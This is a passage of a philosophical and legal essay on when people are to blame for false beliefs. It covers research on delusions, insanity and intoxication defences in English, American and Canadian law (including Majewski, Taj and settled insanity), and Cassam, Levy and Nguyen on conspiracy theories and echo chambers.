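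In *Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias*, Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015) reviewed 55 studies of people with *psychosis*, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions or hallucinations. In 33 comparisons covering 1,935 people, those with psychosis needed less information before deciding than healthy people did, by about half a standard deviation (g = −0.53). Between 48 and 60 per cent of people with psychosis decided after one or two beads, as did about 29 per cent of healthy participants. The groups therefore overlap a great deal. If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with psychosis would decide sooner than a randomly chosen healthy person only about 65 per cent of the time.

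The link with delusions themselves is weaker. Among people with psychosis, those with current delusions decided only 0.6 beads sooner than those without, and the severity of delusions was barely related to how many beads people needed (correlation about −0.1, which could be due to chance). Dudley and colleagues also warn that most experimenters knew which participants were patients and could have influenced them.

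Other reviews disagree about how closely the bias is tied to delusions. McLean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017), in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, compared groups across 35 studies. People with schizophrenia who had current delusions jumped to conclusions more than those who did not, who did so no more than healthy people. But *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), a review of 42 studies with about 7,600 participants, mostly from the general population, found no meaningful relationship between hasty decisions and how many delusion-like ideas people reported. The review suggests that either the two are unrelated or the tests measure at least one of them badly. It still found that people with current delusions decided faster than the general population.

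In one large study, the difference between patients and healthy people was not statistically significant. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* describes the study, in which 300 patients and 51 healthy people completed a version of the task with fish in place of beads. Of the patients, 53 per cent jumped to conclusions, compared with 41 per cent of the healthy group.

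### Ignoring evidence against a belief

The beads task measures how much evidence people want before they decide. But the husband's critics would say that he has already decided and won't reconsider, and another task comes closer to testing that. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* illustrates this task with an example. Participants read that Jenny can't fall asleep and rate several explanations, such as that she is nervous about an exam or worried about her ill mother. They then learn that she can't wait for morning, which makes both explanations much less likely, and it gradually becomes clear that she is excited about Christmas. Someone who keeps rating the exam as plausible has a *bias against disconfirming evidence*.

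McLean and colleagues found eight studies of this bias. It was stronger in people with schizophrenia who had current delusions than in those who did not. People with psychiatric illnesses that don't involve delusions showed no more of it than healthy people.

*Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier reviews, covers the broader trait of belief inflexibility. Among people with psychotic disorders, this trait had a medium-sized association with the severity of their delusions and a medium to large one with how firmly they held them. The problem may extend beyond unwelcome evidence. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes a study of 43 patients with delusions, in which the severely deluded made less use of new information whether it counted for or against an explanation.

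These results give some support to the idea that people with delusions respond less well to evidence. But they are averages, and most of the studies compare groups at one time, so they can't show whether the bias causes the delusion. The studies also mostly use neutral subjects like beads, whereas on McHugh's account, responsibility depends on the process behind a particular belief. The husband might reason well about the beads and still be unable to reason about his wife. More than a quarter of healthy people also jump to conclusions, so if doing so were an excuse, they would have it too.

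### Could he have believed otherwise?

Bortolotti and Miyazono argue that many people with delusions are not to blame for them because they could not have believed otherwise. On their definition, a person could have believed otherwise if he could have looked for evidence or reasoned in a way that would have changed his mind. In one of their examples, a defence minister relaxes on the beach instead of reading a report on fraud in the army. Reading it would have corrected his beliefs, so he is to blame for them. He would have an excuse if he had tried to read it but an administrative error had kept the password from him.

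The minister still seems blameworthy in two other versions of the case. In one, the report is locked but he never tries to open it, so the lock isn't why he is ignorant. In the other, he can't open it because he lazily lost the password. Bortolotti and Miyazono conclude that a person is not to blame for a belief if he holds it partly because he could not have believed otherwise, and if he is not responsible for that inability.

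Their best evidence that this applies to delusions is a 2004 study by Daniel Freeman and colleagues, who asked people with delusions for any other explanation of the experiences behind them. Three quarters could not suggest even an unlikely one. More evidence may not help someone who can't see what else it could support. But these people already had their delusions, as Bortolotti and Miyazono point out, so the study doesn't show what they could have believed when the delusions began. The other quarter did suggest an alternative, which is one reason to excuse many people with delusions but not all.

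Racists may also refuse to consider any alternative. Bortolotti and Miyazono answer that it is an open question whether racists are unable to consider one, and that some may be responsible for letting their biases take over, like the minister who lost his password. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a belief's resistance to evidence is not enough to excuse the believer. We also have to know why it resists and whether that is his fault.

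### Bill and Breivik

Lisa Bortolotti, Matthew Broome, Matteo Mameli and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argue that if delusions differ from ordinary beliefs only in degree, a court can't settle whether someone is responsible just by establishing that he had a delusion. Ordinary beliefs can also be biased or hard to give up. Most people think they are better than average and underestimate their chances of misfortune. A man who badly wants his wife to be faithful may explain away every sign that she isn't. People generally hate to give up a hypothesis once they have adopted it, including many conspiracy theorists who have no disorder.

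In 2010, Broome, Bortolotti and Mameli discussed the case of Bill, who attacks his neighbour. Even if a delusion led to the attack, whether it excuses him depends a great deal on its content. Suppose Bill thinks his neighbour is about to stab him. If he were right, he would be defending himself. But if he thinks his neighbour has been mocking him through the wall, he would have no right to attack him even if that were true.

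In 2011 Jeremiah Wright killed his seven-year-old son, believing that the boy was a resuscitation dummy that the government had placed in his home as part of an experiment. If he had been right, he would only have destroyed equipment. The court found him not guilty by reason of insanity.

In 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway. He claimed to lead an organisation of Knights Templar that, according to the police, did not exist. The first psychiatric report diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia and treated some of his beliefs as bizarre delusions. The second noted that he had never shown signs of hallucinations, and diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder with pathological lying. Under Norwegian law at the time, anyone who was psychotic when he acted could not be held criminally responsible, so the choice between the reports decided whether Breivik went to prison or into compulsory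 treatment. The court accepted the second report and sentenced him to 21 years.

The four philosophers think too much depended on the diagnosis. Breivik could have acted on his belief that multiculturalism was ruining Norway by joining a political party or campaigning against it. His beliefs help explain the killings but would not have justified them even if true.

Someone so out of touch with reality that his beliefs seem absurd even to people from his own background may also be bad at deciding what to do. This is a better reason to take psychosis seriously than the oddness of the beliefs. The four philosophers accept that decision-making may be impaired in this way but say that this needs testing. People with the same diagnosis differ widely, and some with schizophrenia live well and keep their delusions partly under control.

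Their argument shows that a diagnosis is not enough to excuse someone, but it doesn't show that we should treat delusions like any other irrational belief when we assign blame. A difference of degree can still matter. For example, everyone is sometimes tired, but we still excuse a person who is too exhausted to follow what others are saying.

### Epistemic innocence

Some delusions may do the believer some good. Bortolotti (2014), in *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions*, discusses BX, a musician who became quadriplegic after a car accident. His partner broke off contact soon afterwards. Over the following year, BX came to believe that they were happily married, and he became tearful and agitated when staff challenged this. They stopped doing so, but were careful not to encourage the belief. The delusion faded around the time he finished his rehabilitation.

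Bortolotti calls a delusion *epistemically innocent* if it brings a significant epistemic benefit when the person adopts it, and no other belief available to him at the time could have brought the same benefit. BX's delusion may have protected him from a depression that would have made it hard to concentrate, talk to people or learn anything. Such protection is an epistemic benefit, even though the belief is false, because it preserves his ability to acquire knowledge.

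She does not claim that such a belief is justified or good overall. The relief often doesn't last, because other people challenge the delusion and it conflicts with the person's own experience. She models innocence on a legal defence of justification, in which someone breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. Her example is Ann, who injures Ben to stop him from detonating a bomb. Ann doesn't need an excuse, because what she did was acceptable in the circumstances.

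Blamelessness differs from innocence because it depends on whether the person is at fault, not on whether the belief did any good. The guest with the drugged orange juice was blameless when she thought that someone was about to attack her, but the belief didn't benefit her. The husband may be blameless in the same way. Sullivan-Bissett argues that delusions like his can also be innocent, since finding an explanation for a disturbing experience can relieve the anxiety it causes. But if the belief that his wife is an impostor only frightens him, he is no less excused.

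Innocence would also be a poor test of responsibility because healthy people can meet the second condition. Sullivan-Bissett distinguishes three ways a better belief can be unavailable. The person may have no access to the information it rests on, as with severe memory loss. He may want too badly for it to be false. Or it may strike him as too implausible to consider, as natural selection does to someone sure that a designer made the human eye. Few people would excuse a believer just for a strong wish or a failure of imagination.

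### The insanity defence

The best-known legal rules on when people with delusions are responsible for their actions come from an 1843 case. Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, shot and killed the prime minister's secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. The jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that, to be excused, a defendant must show that a disease of the mind had caused such a defect of reason that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong.

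Wright could meet the first part of this test, since he didn't know that he was killing a child. The judges added a separate rule for someone who has a delusion on one subject but is otherwise sane. Under this rule, the court should treat him as if the facts were as he believed. He goes free if he kills a man who he thinks is trying to kill him, because he would have been acting in self-defence, but he is liable to punishment if he kills in revenge for a supposed injury to his reputation or fortune. The two versions of Bill differ in the same way.

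The rule would make sense if Maher's theory were true of every delusion. It is fair to hold a person responsible for acting on misleading experiences if he reasons normally from them. But if his delusion also affects how he weighs dangers and alternatives, the rule requires him to respond sensibly when he can't think clearly about his situation. M'Naghten himself might well have failed the rule's test, since even real persecution by a political party wouldn't justify shooting anyone.

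American states vary in the insanity defences they allow, and in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020) the Supreme Court considered one of the narrowest rules. James Kahler had killed four members of his family, and his lawyers said he was severely depressed. In Kansas, a defendant can use mental illness to show that he lacked the intent the crime requires, but it is no defence that his illness kept him from knowing the act was wrong. He can raise his illness again at sentencing. The court held, by six votes to three, that the Constitution does not require states to adopt a test based on moral understanding, but it did not decide whether the Kansas rule was wise.

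Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, compared a defendant who kills a man because he thinks the man is a dog with one who kills a man because he thinks a dog has ordered him to. In Kansas the first has a defence, since he didn't intend to kill a person, but the second does not. Breyer saw no moral difference between them, and it is hard to find one. Both acted on beliefs that they may have been unable to correct, and the Kansas rule distinguishes them only by what those beliefs were about.

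### Excusing too much and excusing too little

Kansas gives mental illness some legal relevance, but its rule still shows why treating mental illness as irrelevant is wrong, because someone who intends to kill may be unable to see any reason not to. The beads experiments and the studies of disconfirming evidence concern groups, so they don't prove that a particular person was unable to see one. But they make it unreasonable to assume that everyone with a delusion could have corrected it by thinking a little harder.

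It is just as unreasonable to assume that illness always excuses. The husband's delusion has nothing to do with his tax return, so it doesn't excuse errors there. Some people are partly responsible for their condition, for example through drug use, though Bortolotti and Miyazono point out that addiction may excuse that too. People who are thought incapable of responsibility can also easily lose credibility. If the husband reports a burglary, the police may ignore him because of what he believes about his wife, although he can still notice a broken window.

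Gibson, in *Self-deception in and out of illness*, offers a way to excuse people with delusions without treating them as passive victims of a disease. He thinks someone deceives himself if he wants a belief to be true and therefore intentionally fails to look for, or take in, the evidence against it. Some people with delusions do this, so their beliefs express something about what they want. But Gibson denies that they are to blame, because illness can still excuse them. BX might be an example, since he clearly wanted his partner back.

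A person can also have an excuse for a delusion but not for how he acts on it. If the husband hits the woman he takes for an impostor, his delusion doesn't explain why he thought it was acceptable to hit her. He could have left the house or rung the police, as he presumably would with any other stranger who refused to leave. If he was calm enough to think of this, he deserves considerable blame for hitting her, even if nobody could have persuaded him that she was his wife. If he was terrified and believed she was about to kill him, he probably deserves little or none.

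## When is a false belief caused by a drug the person's own fault?

Unlike the husband, who did nothing to bring on his delusion, people who take drugs sometimes cause their own false beliefs, and courts have long held this against them. In 1551 an English court explained why it would hang a man who killed someone while too drunk to understand what he was doing. The judges said that he acted in ignorance, but they still blamed him because his ignorance "was occasioned by his own act and folly" and he could have avoided it. The Court of Appeal quoted this passage in *Taj v The Crown* (2018) and relied on the same principle.

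Suppose four people each push a stranger down some steps, sure that he is about to attack them.

- The guest drank orange juice that someone had secretly drugged.
- Tom took a sleeping tablet that his doctor had prescribed, at the right dose, and had a reaction that neither of them could have predicted.
- Nadia ate magic mushrooms at a party because she enjoys them.
- Frank took amphetamines for ten years. He stopped three months ago but still hears threatening voices, and his doctors have diagnosed a lasting psychosis.

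All four have the same false belief, and none can think clearly at the top of the steps. If some are more to blame than others, it must be because of what they could have foreseen earlier.

Neither the guest nor Tom could have foreseen what happened. But if Tom takes another tablet next week, knowing what the last one did to him, he will no longer have that excuse. Nadia knew that the mushrooms would change how things looked to her, which was why she ate them. She had less reason to expect that she would feel persecuted, and less still that she would hurt someone. Frank's case is harder because he made the same choice hundreds of times. When he first tried amphetamines, he could hardly have foreseen attacking a stranger ten years later. His first bout of paranoia was a clear warning, but by then he may have been addicted and much less able to stop.

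### Drugs with known dangers

In English law, people who claim self-defence can usually rely on the facts as they genuinely believed them to be, however unreasonable the belief, provided that the force they used was reasonable on those facts. In a case from 1983, Gladstone Williams assaulted a man who seemed to be attacking a youth but was in fact holding on to the youth, who had robbed someone. The Lord Chief Justice said that if Williams really held his belief, its unreasonableness was "neither here nor there". But section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 does not let people rely on mistaken beliefs "attributable to intoxication that was voluntarily induced". So the guest can rely on her mistake but Nadia cannot, even though a sober person who made the same mistake through carelessness could.

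The reasoning behind this exception comes largely from *Majewski*, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. Majewski had fought in a pub and attacked several police officers. According to the judgment in vLex's *R v Majewski*, his defence was that he had mixed drugs with alcohol and remembered almost nothing. A doctor testified that this mixture would cause aggressive, paranoid behaviour. The Lords upheld his conviction. For crimes of *specific intent*, such as attempted murder, the prosecution must prove that the defendant had a particular intention, and his intoxication may help to show that he didn't. Assault is a crime of *basic intent*, for which recklessness is enough, and the Lords held that Majewski had been reckless in taking the drugs.

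Lord Edmund-Davies defended the rule by citing the case of Lipman, who took a hallucinatory drug and thought he was fighting for his life against snakes. He killed his companion by stuffing bedclothes down her throat, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Lord Edmund-Davies thought it would be disastrous to let such men go free, even if the rule did not comply with "strict logic".

Drugs don't excuse a specific intention either, if the defendant formed one. The Court of Appeal's *R v Matteo Bottarelli* (2026) concerns a hospital gardener who took a large amount of heroin and crack cocaine and attacked two colleagues, one with a scalpel and the other with a mattock. He believed that his colleagues somehow knew about cameras in his ceiling. He admitted meaning to hurt both men badly but denied meaning to kill them. The trial judge told the jury that an intention to kill counts even if the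 person would never have formed it sober. The gardener's appeal was about whether the judge should also have told the jury to consider the drugs when deciding what he had intended. He did not argue that his paranoia excused him.

The *Majewski* rule presumes that taking the drug was reckless, but with some drugs it may not be. Hardie took some old Valium tablets to calm his nerves and then started a fire in the flat where he had been living. In e-lawresources' *R v Hardie*, Lord Justice Parker notes that someone had told Hardie the tablets would do him no harm. There was no evidence that it was known to Hardie "or even generally known" that such a dose could make a person aggressive or unable to appreciate risks to others. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal, although he had taken the Valium deliberately and without a prescription. Parker's mention of general knowledge suggests that a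 person may be at fault for not knowing what most people know about a drug.

Tom has a stronger case than Hardie because he followed his doctor's instructions, but his case would be weaker if he took a second tablet. In e-lawresources' *R v Bailey*, a man blamed an attack on low blood sugar, which he said had left him unconscious of what he was doing. Lord Justice Griffiths said that the prosecution had to prove recklessness, and that it mattered whether the man knew that his actions or inaction were likely to make him aggressive or uncontrolled. After the first tablet, Tom would know that another was likely to affect him in this way.

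### After the drug has worn off

No one could show that Simon Taj had alcohol or drugs in his body when he attacked a man he believed was a terrorist. In January 2016, he stopped his van to help Mohammed Awain, an electrician whose car had broken down and was smoking. Taj became suspicious and rang 999, and the wires and equipment in the car convinced him that Awain had a bomb. The police came, inspected the car and concluded that Awain was not a terrorist. Taj drove away but kept thinking about the bomb, then came back and beat Awain around the head with a tyre lever. When an officer tried to restrain him, he asked why she was arresting him, since Awain was "the terrorist".

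Taj had drunk heavily on the Friday night, drunk four pints of beer on the Saturday, and used cocaine in the preceding weeks. Psychiatrists for both sides agreed that he had a drug-induced psychosis, and the prosecution never disputed that his belief was sincere. His lawyers argued that the exception in section 76 applies only to people who are intoxicated at the time. The Court of Appeal held that it also covers a mistake "immediately and proximately consequent upon earlier drink or drug-taking", but not a long-term mental illness that drugs or alcohol helped to bring on. The judges upheld his conviction for attempted murder and added that he would have lost anyway, because no jury could have found that he had used reasonable force against an unarmed man whom the police had already cleared.

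The same court had been more lenient with a man named Harris in 2013. Harris drank heavily when he was depressed, and after he suddenly stopped he became psychotic. He heard voices, tried to cut the grass with an electric mower that wasn't plugged in, and set fire to his semi-detached house. He said it had never occurred to him that he was endangering his neighbours. The trial judge treated him as if he had been drunk. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong, because he was mentally ill and no longer intoxicated when he set the fire. Lord Justice Hughes accepted that there was an argument for treating an illness caused by a person's own fault like drunkenness. But he said that many mental illnesses stem from past misconduct, and thought that such a large change in the law needed public debate.

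Taj's trial judge distinguished the two men by saying that Taj was reacting to drink and drugs, whereas Harris was suffering from their absence. The medical difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should affect blame. What each man knew seems much more relevant. Taj admitted that by age 21 he knew alcohol and cocaine could make him paranoid and aggressive, and he had been detained under the Mental Health Act in 2009. But Harris had also become psychotic before when he stopped drinking. If Taj should have known better than to start drinking that weekend, Harris arguably should have too.

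The ruling could also deny the defence to someone who had no such warning. The Court of Appeal mentioned what Taj knew, but its reading of section 76 doesn't require that knowledge. A student who became psychotic the day after trying cocaine for the first time would apparently lose the defence just as Taj did.

In *Dangerous and Delusional*, Child, Crombag and Sullivan draw on the experts' reports on Taj and distinguish two ways a delusion might matter. It might show that the defendant lacked the guilty state of mind a crime requires, or had a defence. More fundamentally, it might show that he was not a rational agent and should not be convicted at all. This is close to the difference between an excuse and an exemption. If Taj was temporarily unable to respond to evidence, as his reaction to the police suggests, then he can't be to blame for failing to believe them, and any blame for the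 attack has to come from his earlier drinking and drug-taking.

### Settled insanity

In the United States, courts don't accept intoxication or withdrawal as grounds for an insanity defence, however disturbed the person was. But since the mid-nineteenth century they have allowed the defence when drug or alcohol use causes a disorder that outlasts the intoxication, a doctrine known as settled insanity. *Settled Insanity* reports that at least 29 states and the District of Columbia accept the doctrine, while Colorado and a few others reject it. Under criteria from the California courts, the disorder must be fixed and stable, last for a reasonable time, and not depend solely on taking the drug and on how long its effects last. The defendant must also meet the state's ordinary test of insanity, often a version of the M'Naghten rules.

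Frank would have a good chance of meeting these criteria. A similar case reached the highest court in Massachusetts in 2020. Aldo Dunphe, a heavy cannabis user, had grown increasingly paranoid and agreed to enter a psychiatric unit. There he killed another patient, believing that the patient was his abusive father, who had returned by time travel. The defence expert diagnosed schizophrenia and said that Dunphe thought he was defending himself. The prosecution's expert attributed his psychosis to cannabis withdrawal. The jury convicted him of murder, but the court overturned the verdict because the judge's instructions could have led jurors to think that any consequence of voluntary drug use ruled out insanity. The court said that if Dunphe had a mental disease, its origins were irrelevant.

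A psychosis can count as "settled" even if it is short. In *People v. Kelly* (1973), a young woman who had taken mescaline and LSD at least fifty times stabbed her mother, believing that her parents were devils. She had taken mescaline the day before. The California Supreme Court held that her psychosis, though temporary, was a complete defence because it was not limited to periods when she was intoxicated. Taj, who attacked Awain the day after his last known drink, received an extended sentence of 19 years, 14 of them in custody. Harris, on the other hand, might have done worse in America, where courts exclude withdrawal from the defence.

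The usual justification for the doctrine is that people who take drugs don't want or seek a lasting mental illness. But Nadia didn't want to feel persecuted either, and Frank took the risk far more often than she did. A critic quoted in *Settled Insanity* thinks repeated drug use like Frank's is, if anything, more blameworthy. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in *Bieber v. People* (Justia), where the defence had proposed instructing the jury that it was "immaterial" whether amphetamines had caused the defendant's insanity. A dissenting judge replied that limits on the intoxication defence are irrelevant to someone who has an actual disease of the mind when he isn't intoxicated (Cetient).

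*Settled Insanity* argues more convincingly that doctors often can't separate what the drugs did from what the person was already prone to. Many people with a drug-induced psychosis later develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. After his trial, Taj became manic in custody, and a psychiatrist diagnosed bipolar disorder. The psychiatrist thought it "certainly very possible" that Taj would have had symptoms on the day of the attack without drink or drugs. The Court of Appeal replied that this did not rule out drink and drugs as the cause. That is true, but it makes much of his blame depend on a medical question that may have no clear answer.

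California has since limited its own doctrine. A state law now bars an insanity defence based solely on voluntary drug or alcohol use, even if that use has caused a settled disorder, according to a 1999 decision quoted by Alexi, a legal research service.

| | England | Most American states |
|---|---|---|
| The guest | Can rely on her mistaken belief | Has a defence of involuntary intoxication |
| Tom, after his first tablet | Can probably rely on his mistaken belief | Probably has the same defence as the guest |
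| Nadia | Cannot rely on her mistaken belief | Has no insanity defence |
| Frank | Can rely on his mistaken belief, if the force was reasonable, or plead insanity | Can plead settled insanity |

### Canada's negligence test

Under Canadian law, responsibility now depends more directly on what a person could have foreseen. In January 2018, Matthew Brown drank alcohol and ate magic mushrooms at a party in Calgary, then broke into a house and attacked a woman. According to a summary on judges-juges.ca, the trial judge found that he was in a delirium so extreme that it was "akin to automatism", a state in which a person is unaware of what he is doing or cannot consciously control it. Section 33.1 of the Criminal Code ruled out this defence for aggravated assault if the defendant had intoxicated himself. *Innocent if Intoxicated* (2022), from the Centre for Constitutional Studies, recounts that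 Brown argued the section violated his constitutional rights. The trial judge agreed and acquitted him, but the Alberta Court of Appeal convicted him of the assault.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2022) reports that the court restored his acquittal. The old section's main flaw was that it let a court convict someone of a violent crime without proof that he could have foreseen losing control or hurting anybody.

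Parliament rewrote the section within weeks, and *The Defence of Extreme Intoxication Akin to Automatism* (2022), a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights, examined the new law that December. A court can now convict a person in Brown's state if he took the drugs with markedly less care than a reasonable person would have shown. The court must consider whether it was foreseeable that the drugs could cause extreme intoxication and lead him to harm someone. It must also consider anything he did to reduce the risk, such as asking a sober friend to stay with him. This is a test of negligence, so a person can fail it without having thought about the danger. Volitionists, who trace blame to a knowing fault, would still object to that.

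The change may not help Nadia. Mondaq's *What Is Automatism and Can It Justify Violent Criminal Behaviour in Canada* explains that the Supreme Court said it was not dealing with ordinary drunkenness. In a brief to Parliament, Parent argues that a fully conscious person with delusions is not in a state of automatism, though he may have a defence of mental disorder. Nadia knew that she was pushing a man and could control her arms, but she was mistaken about whether she needed to push him.

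### Careless about what?

Nadia may well have been careless in eating the mushrooms, but it doesn't follow that she was careless about whether the stranger was attacking her or whether she would hurt him. Under *Majewski*, carelessness in taking the drug is enough for an assault conviction. Ordinarily, though, a person is reckless about an injury only if she realises that she might cause one, and Nadia may have expected nothing worse than odd colours and an upset stomach. Taj had much more warning. The Court of Appeal accepted that he might not have foreseen a murderous attack on a stranger, but he knew that drink and drugs could make him feel threatened and become aggressive.

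Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 people who eat mushrooms at a party attacks someone. All of them take the same risk, but under a strict rule one is convicted of assault while the others face at most a drugs charge. Clifford would find them equally guilty, since he thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home safely. Someone who thinks luck affects guilt can accept the difference, but taking a one-in-10,000 risk is still a small fault on which to base a conviction for serious violence. If Nadia had attacked people on two of her last ten trips, it would be much easier to blame her for the injury.

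The best argument for strict rules is that they protect victims. One of the Lords in *Majewski* said that without them, the law would not protect people from violence by anyone too intoxicated to know what he was doing. In Canada, women's and victims' groups warned that women and children disproportionately bear the risks of intoxicated violence. Under more lenient rules, defendants could also exaggerate how intoxicated they were, and prosecutors would find their claims hard to disprove. Deterrence is a weaker argument, because a rule about assault can only deter people who think, before they take a drug, that they might assault someone. *Settled Insanity* doubts that punishing people for the long-term effects of drug abuse would do much to discourage it.

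These are reasons for the law to convict Nadia, but they don't show that she is as much to blame as someone who attacks a stranger while sober. A legislature could instead make dangerous intoxication a separate crime, much as it punishes drunk drivers whether or not they hit anyone. Nadia would then be punished for the risk she took, though her victim might reasonably feel that this ignored his injuries. Canada's test is fairer than *Majewski*'s to people whose drug-taking was not markedly careless, but anyone whose drug-taking was is still guilty of the full violent offence. Judges can correct for some of this in sentencing. Taj's judge said that he might have had more sympathy if Taj had not been fully aware of what cocaine and alcohol would do to his mind, and a defendant without that knowledge would deserve more sympathy.

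## What about conspiracy theories, echo chambers and self-deception?

Many people hold false beliefs as stubbornly as Taj did without being ill or having taken anything. Quassim Cassam (2016), in *Vice Epistemology*, invents a man, Oliver, who spends much of his spare time reading about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Oliver thinks that government agents brought down the twin towers with explosives, because he read on a conspiracy website that aircraft couldn't have done it. Reputable studies have shown that they could. Cassam says that Oliver "should know better but doesn't", and most people would probably agree.

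### Is it Oliver's character?

Oliver's reasons are so bad that Cassam thinks we also have to explain why he accepts them. Oliver trusts fringe websites, talk radio and a few like-minded friends, and answers experts with "They would say that, wouldn't they?" He is gullible about some sources and cynical about others. Cassam calls these *intellectual vices*, character traits that get in the way of effective and responsible inquiry. An effective inquiry tends to produce knowledge, and a responsible one follows the evidence and takes due care.

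On this definition, a vice is still a vice even when it happens to lead to the truth. Cassam discusses a story in which a demon has arranged the world so that careless people are right more often than careful ones, and Galileo's lazy, closed-minded brother Schmalileo holds more true beliefs than Galileo. Cassam says Schmalileo is still a bad inquirer, because he ignores the evidence and so isn't justified in his beliefs. Clifford thought much the same about the shipowner whose ship came home safely.

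Cassam is more cautious about blame than "should know better" suggests. He thinks Oliver is open to criticism for his vices but not necessarily to blame for them, since nobody can expect him to correct defects he doesn't know he has. In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Cassam separates responsibility for acquiring a vice from responsibility for failing to change it. People usually acquire their vices as children, so the second kind matters more, and someone who has been brainwashed may have neither. Dolin (2025), in *Against obstructivism*, objects that some traits, such as a good intellectual trait that has not yet matured, obstruct knowledge without deserving blame or criticism.

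Cassam cites studies by the psychologist Viren Swami and his colleagues as evidence that real people resemble Oliver. The best predictor of belief in a conspiracy theory about 9/11 was belief in other conspiracy theories. In another study, the researchers made up a conspiracy theory about the success of Red Bull in Austria, and people who believed in the paranormal were more likely to accept it. Cassam takes these findings as a sign of a general style of thinking. But a person of any character who distrusts governments and newspapers will tend to accept many theories that those sources reject.

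### Or is it his sources?

Neil Levy, the volitionist, used to attribute beliefs like Oliver's to failures of rationality, but he changed his mind while writing *Bad Beliefs* (Levy 2022). He argues there that such beliefs mostly come from people responding sensibly to the evidence they have. If pranksters have altered the map you got from the tourist office, you will get lost however well you read it. Levy calls a belief *bad* if it conflicts with what the relevant authorities believe, even though the evidence for their view, or at least the fact that they hold it, is widely available to the public.

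Levy's main example is the rejection of climate science. Few people on either side could explain how carbon dioxide warms the planet. They rely on *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people respond to it. Someone in a conservative town may notice that his neighbours, the politicians he admires and the apparent experts on television all dismiss the warnings. Levy thinks these are genuine reasons for him to dismiss them too. People who accept climate science also defer to those they trust, but they are lucky that their sources are reliable.

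Levy thinks more intellectual virtue would do little to help. Cassam argued that people should engage with dubious claims, because they lose their right to be confident if they just dismiss them. Levy came across a book by Rex Fleming, who has a doctorate in atmospheric science and denies that carbon dioxide affects global warming. Levy has followed the subject for over a decade, but he couldn't say where Fleming goes wrong. To find out, he would have had to start with a school mathematics textbook. He thinks most people should ignore such books and trust specialists to deal with them.

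Cassam accepts that ordinary people can't learn engineering to answer theories about steel beams, and says they should consult the right experts. In the 3:AM interview *Vices of the Mind, Fake News, Conspiracy Theories, Bullshit etc*, he gives the example of the historian Richard Evans, who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. Cassam trusts Evans and says it is "not hard to figure out why". Levy suspects that Cassam finds Evans's arguments convincing partly because he already knows other historians agree with them. Even careful people can misjudge expertise. The writer Naomi Wolf took "death recorded" in Victorian court records to mean that the prisoner had been executed, when it meant he hadn't. Her doctoral examiners had passed the work, and a prominent lawyer had read the phrase the same way.

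Choosing between experts is even harder when some of them are fakes. Levy calls this *epistemic pollution*. Tobacco companies, and later opponents of climate policy, paid for work that looked like science so that the public wouldn't know whom to believe. People who know about this may also start to distrust real scientists.

This is a good defence of the man in the conservative town, but it fits Oliver less well. Oliver knows that nearly all engineers disagree with him, and Levy's own advice would be to defer to them. Levy says in a note that it is usually irrational to reject the explanations of properly constituted authorities in favour of a conspiracy theory, since people depend so heavily on what others tell them. So Oliver needs a reason to think his websites are more reliable than the engineers. If he has none, he is at fault even by Levy's standards, unless someone has taught him to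 distrust engineers.

### What each view predicts

If Cassam is right, people with intellectual virtues should reject conspiracy theories more often, and do so because they use those virtues. Mark Alfano and his colleagues found that people who scored higher on intellectual humility did accept fewer conspiracy theories and less fake news. Levy doubts humility was the cause. The questionnaire included statements such as "I appreciate being corrected when I make a mistake", and he thinks educated liberals know which answer they are supposed to give.

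Levy's view predicts that people's beliefs will change with their surroundings even when their characters stay the same. He cites Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who came to accept climate science partly through visits to Antarctic research bases. Inglis saw the evidence there, but Levy thinks living alongside the scientists also helped him trust them. Studies have also found that belief in climate change rises in hot weather and falls in cold. This finding is more awkward for Levy than he acknowledges, because people are responding to their surroundings in a way that isn't very sensible, even when they know the difference between weather and climate.

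The two views also imply different remedies. Cassam's view gives schools a reason to teach open-mindedness and care. Levy does not oppose better schools, but would focus on making it harder for people without expertise to look like experts.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of bad social environment that people often confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, people don't hear certain voices, which can happen by accident, for example because all their friends read the same newspaper. In an *echo chamber*, people may hear outside voices all the time, but the group has already taught them that outsiders are dishonest or malicious.

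The difference between a bubble and an echo chamber matters for blame because the remedies differ. Someone in a bubble only needs the missing information, and if he had reason to suspect that he was hearing one side, he could have looked for the other. In an echo chamber, more information may make things worse. If a leader has warned his followers that the newspapers will attack him with lies, each critical article confirms his warning. This gives the followers some reason to trust him more, so a person in an echo chamber can reason quite well and still become more mistaken.

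Nguyen thinks that someone who grows up in an echo chamber may be blameless. A child has to trust somebody before she can judge who deserves it, and if her parents and teachers mislead her about whom to trust, she can think carefully and still carry the mistake into everything she learns later. To escape, Nguyen thinks, she would have to suspend her beliefs about whom to trust and start again. He describes Derek Black, who was brought up as a leader of the American white nationalist movement. Black began to change his mind at college after a Jewish student invited him to Shabbat dinners. He had come across plenty of arguments against racism before then but had not trusted the people who made them.

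Oliver chose his echo chamber as an adult. Before he joined, he presumably trusted engineers about bridges and lifts, and he had no special reason to stop trusting them about towers. He is therefore easier to blame than Black, at least for joining.

### Bad upbringing and choosing not to know

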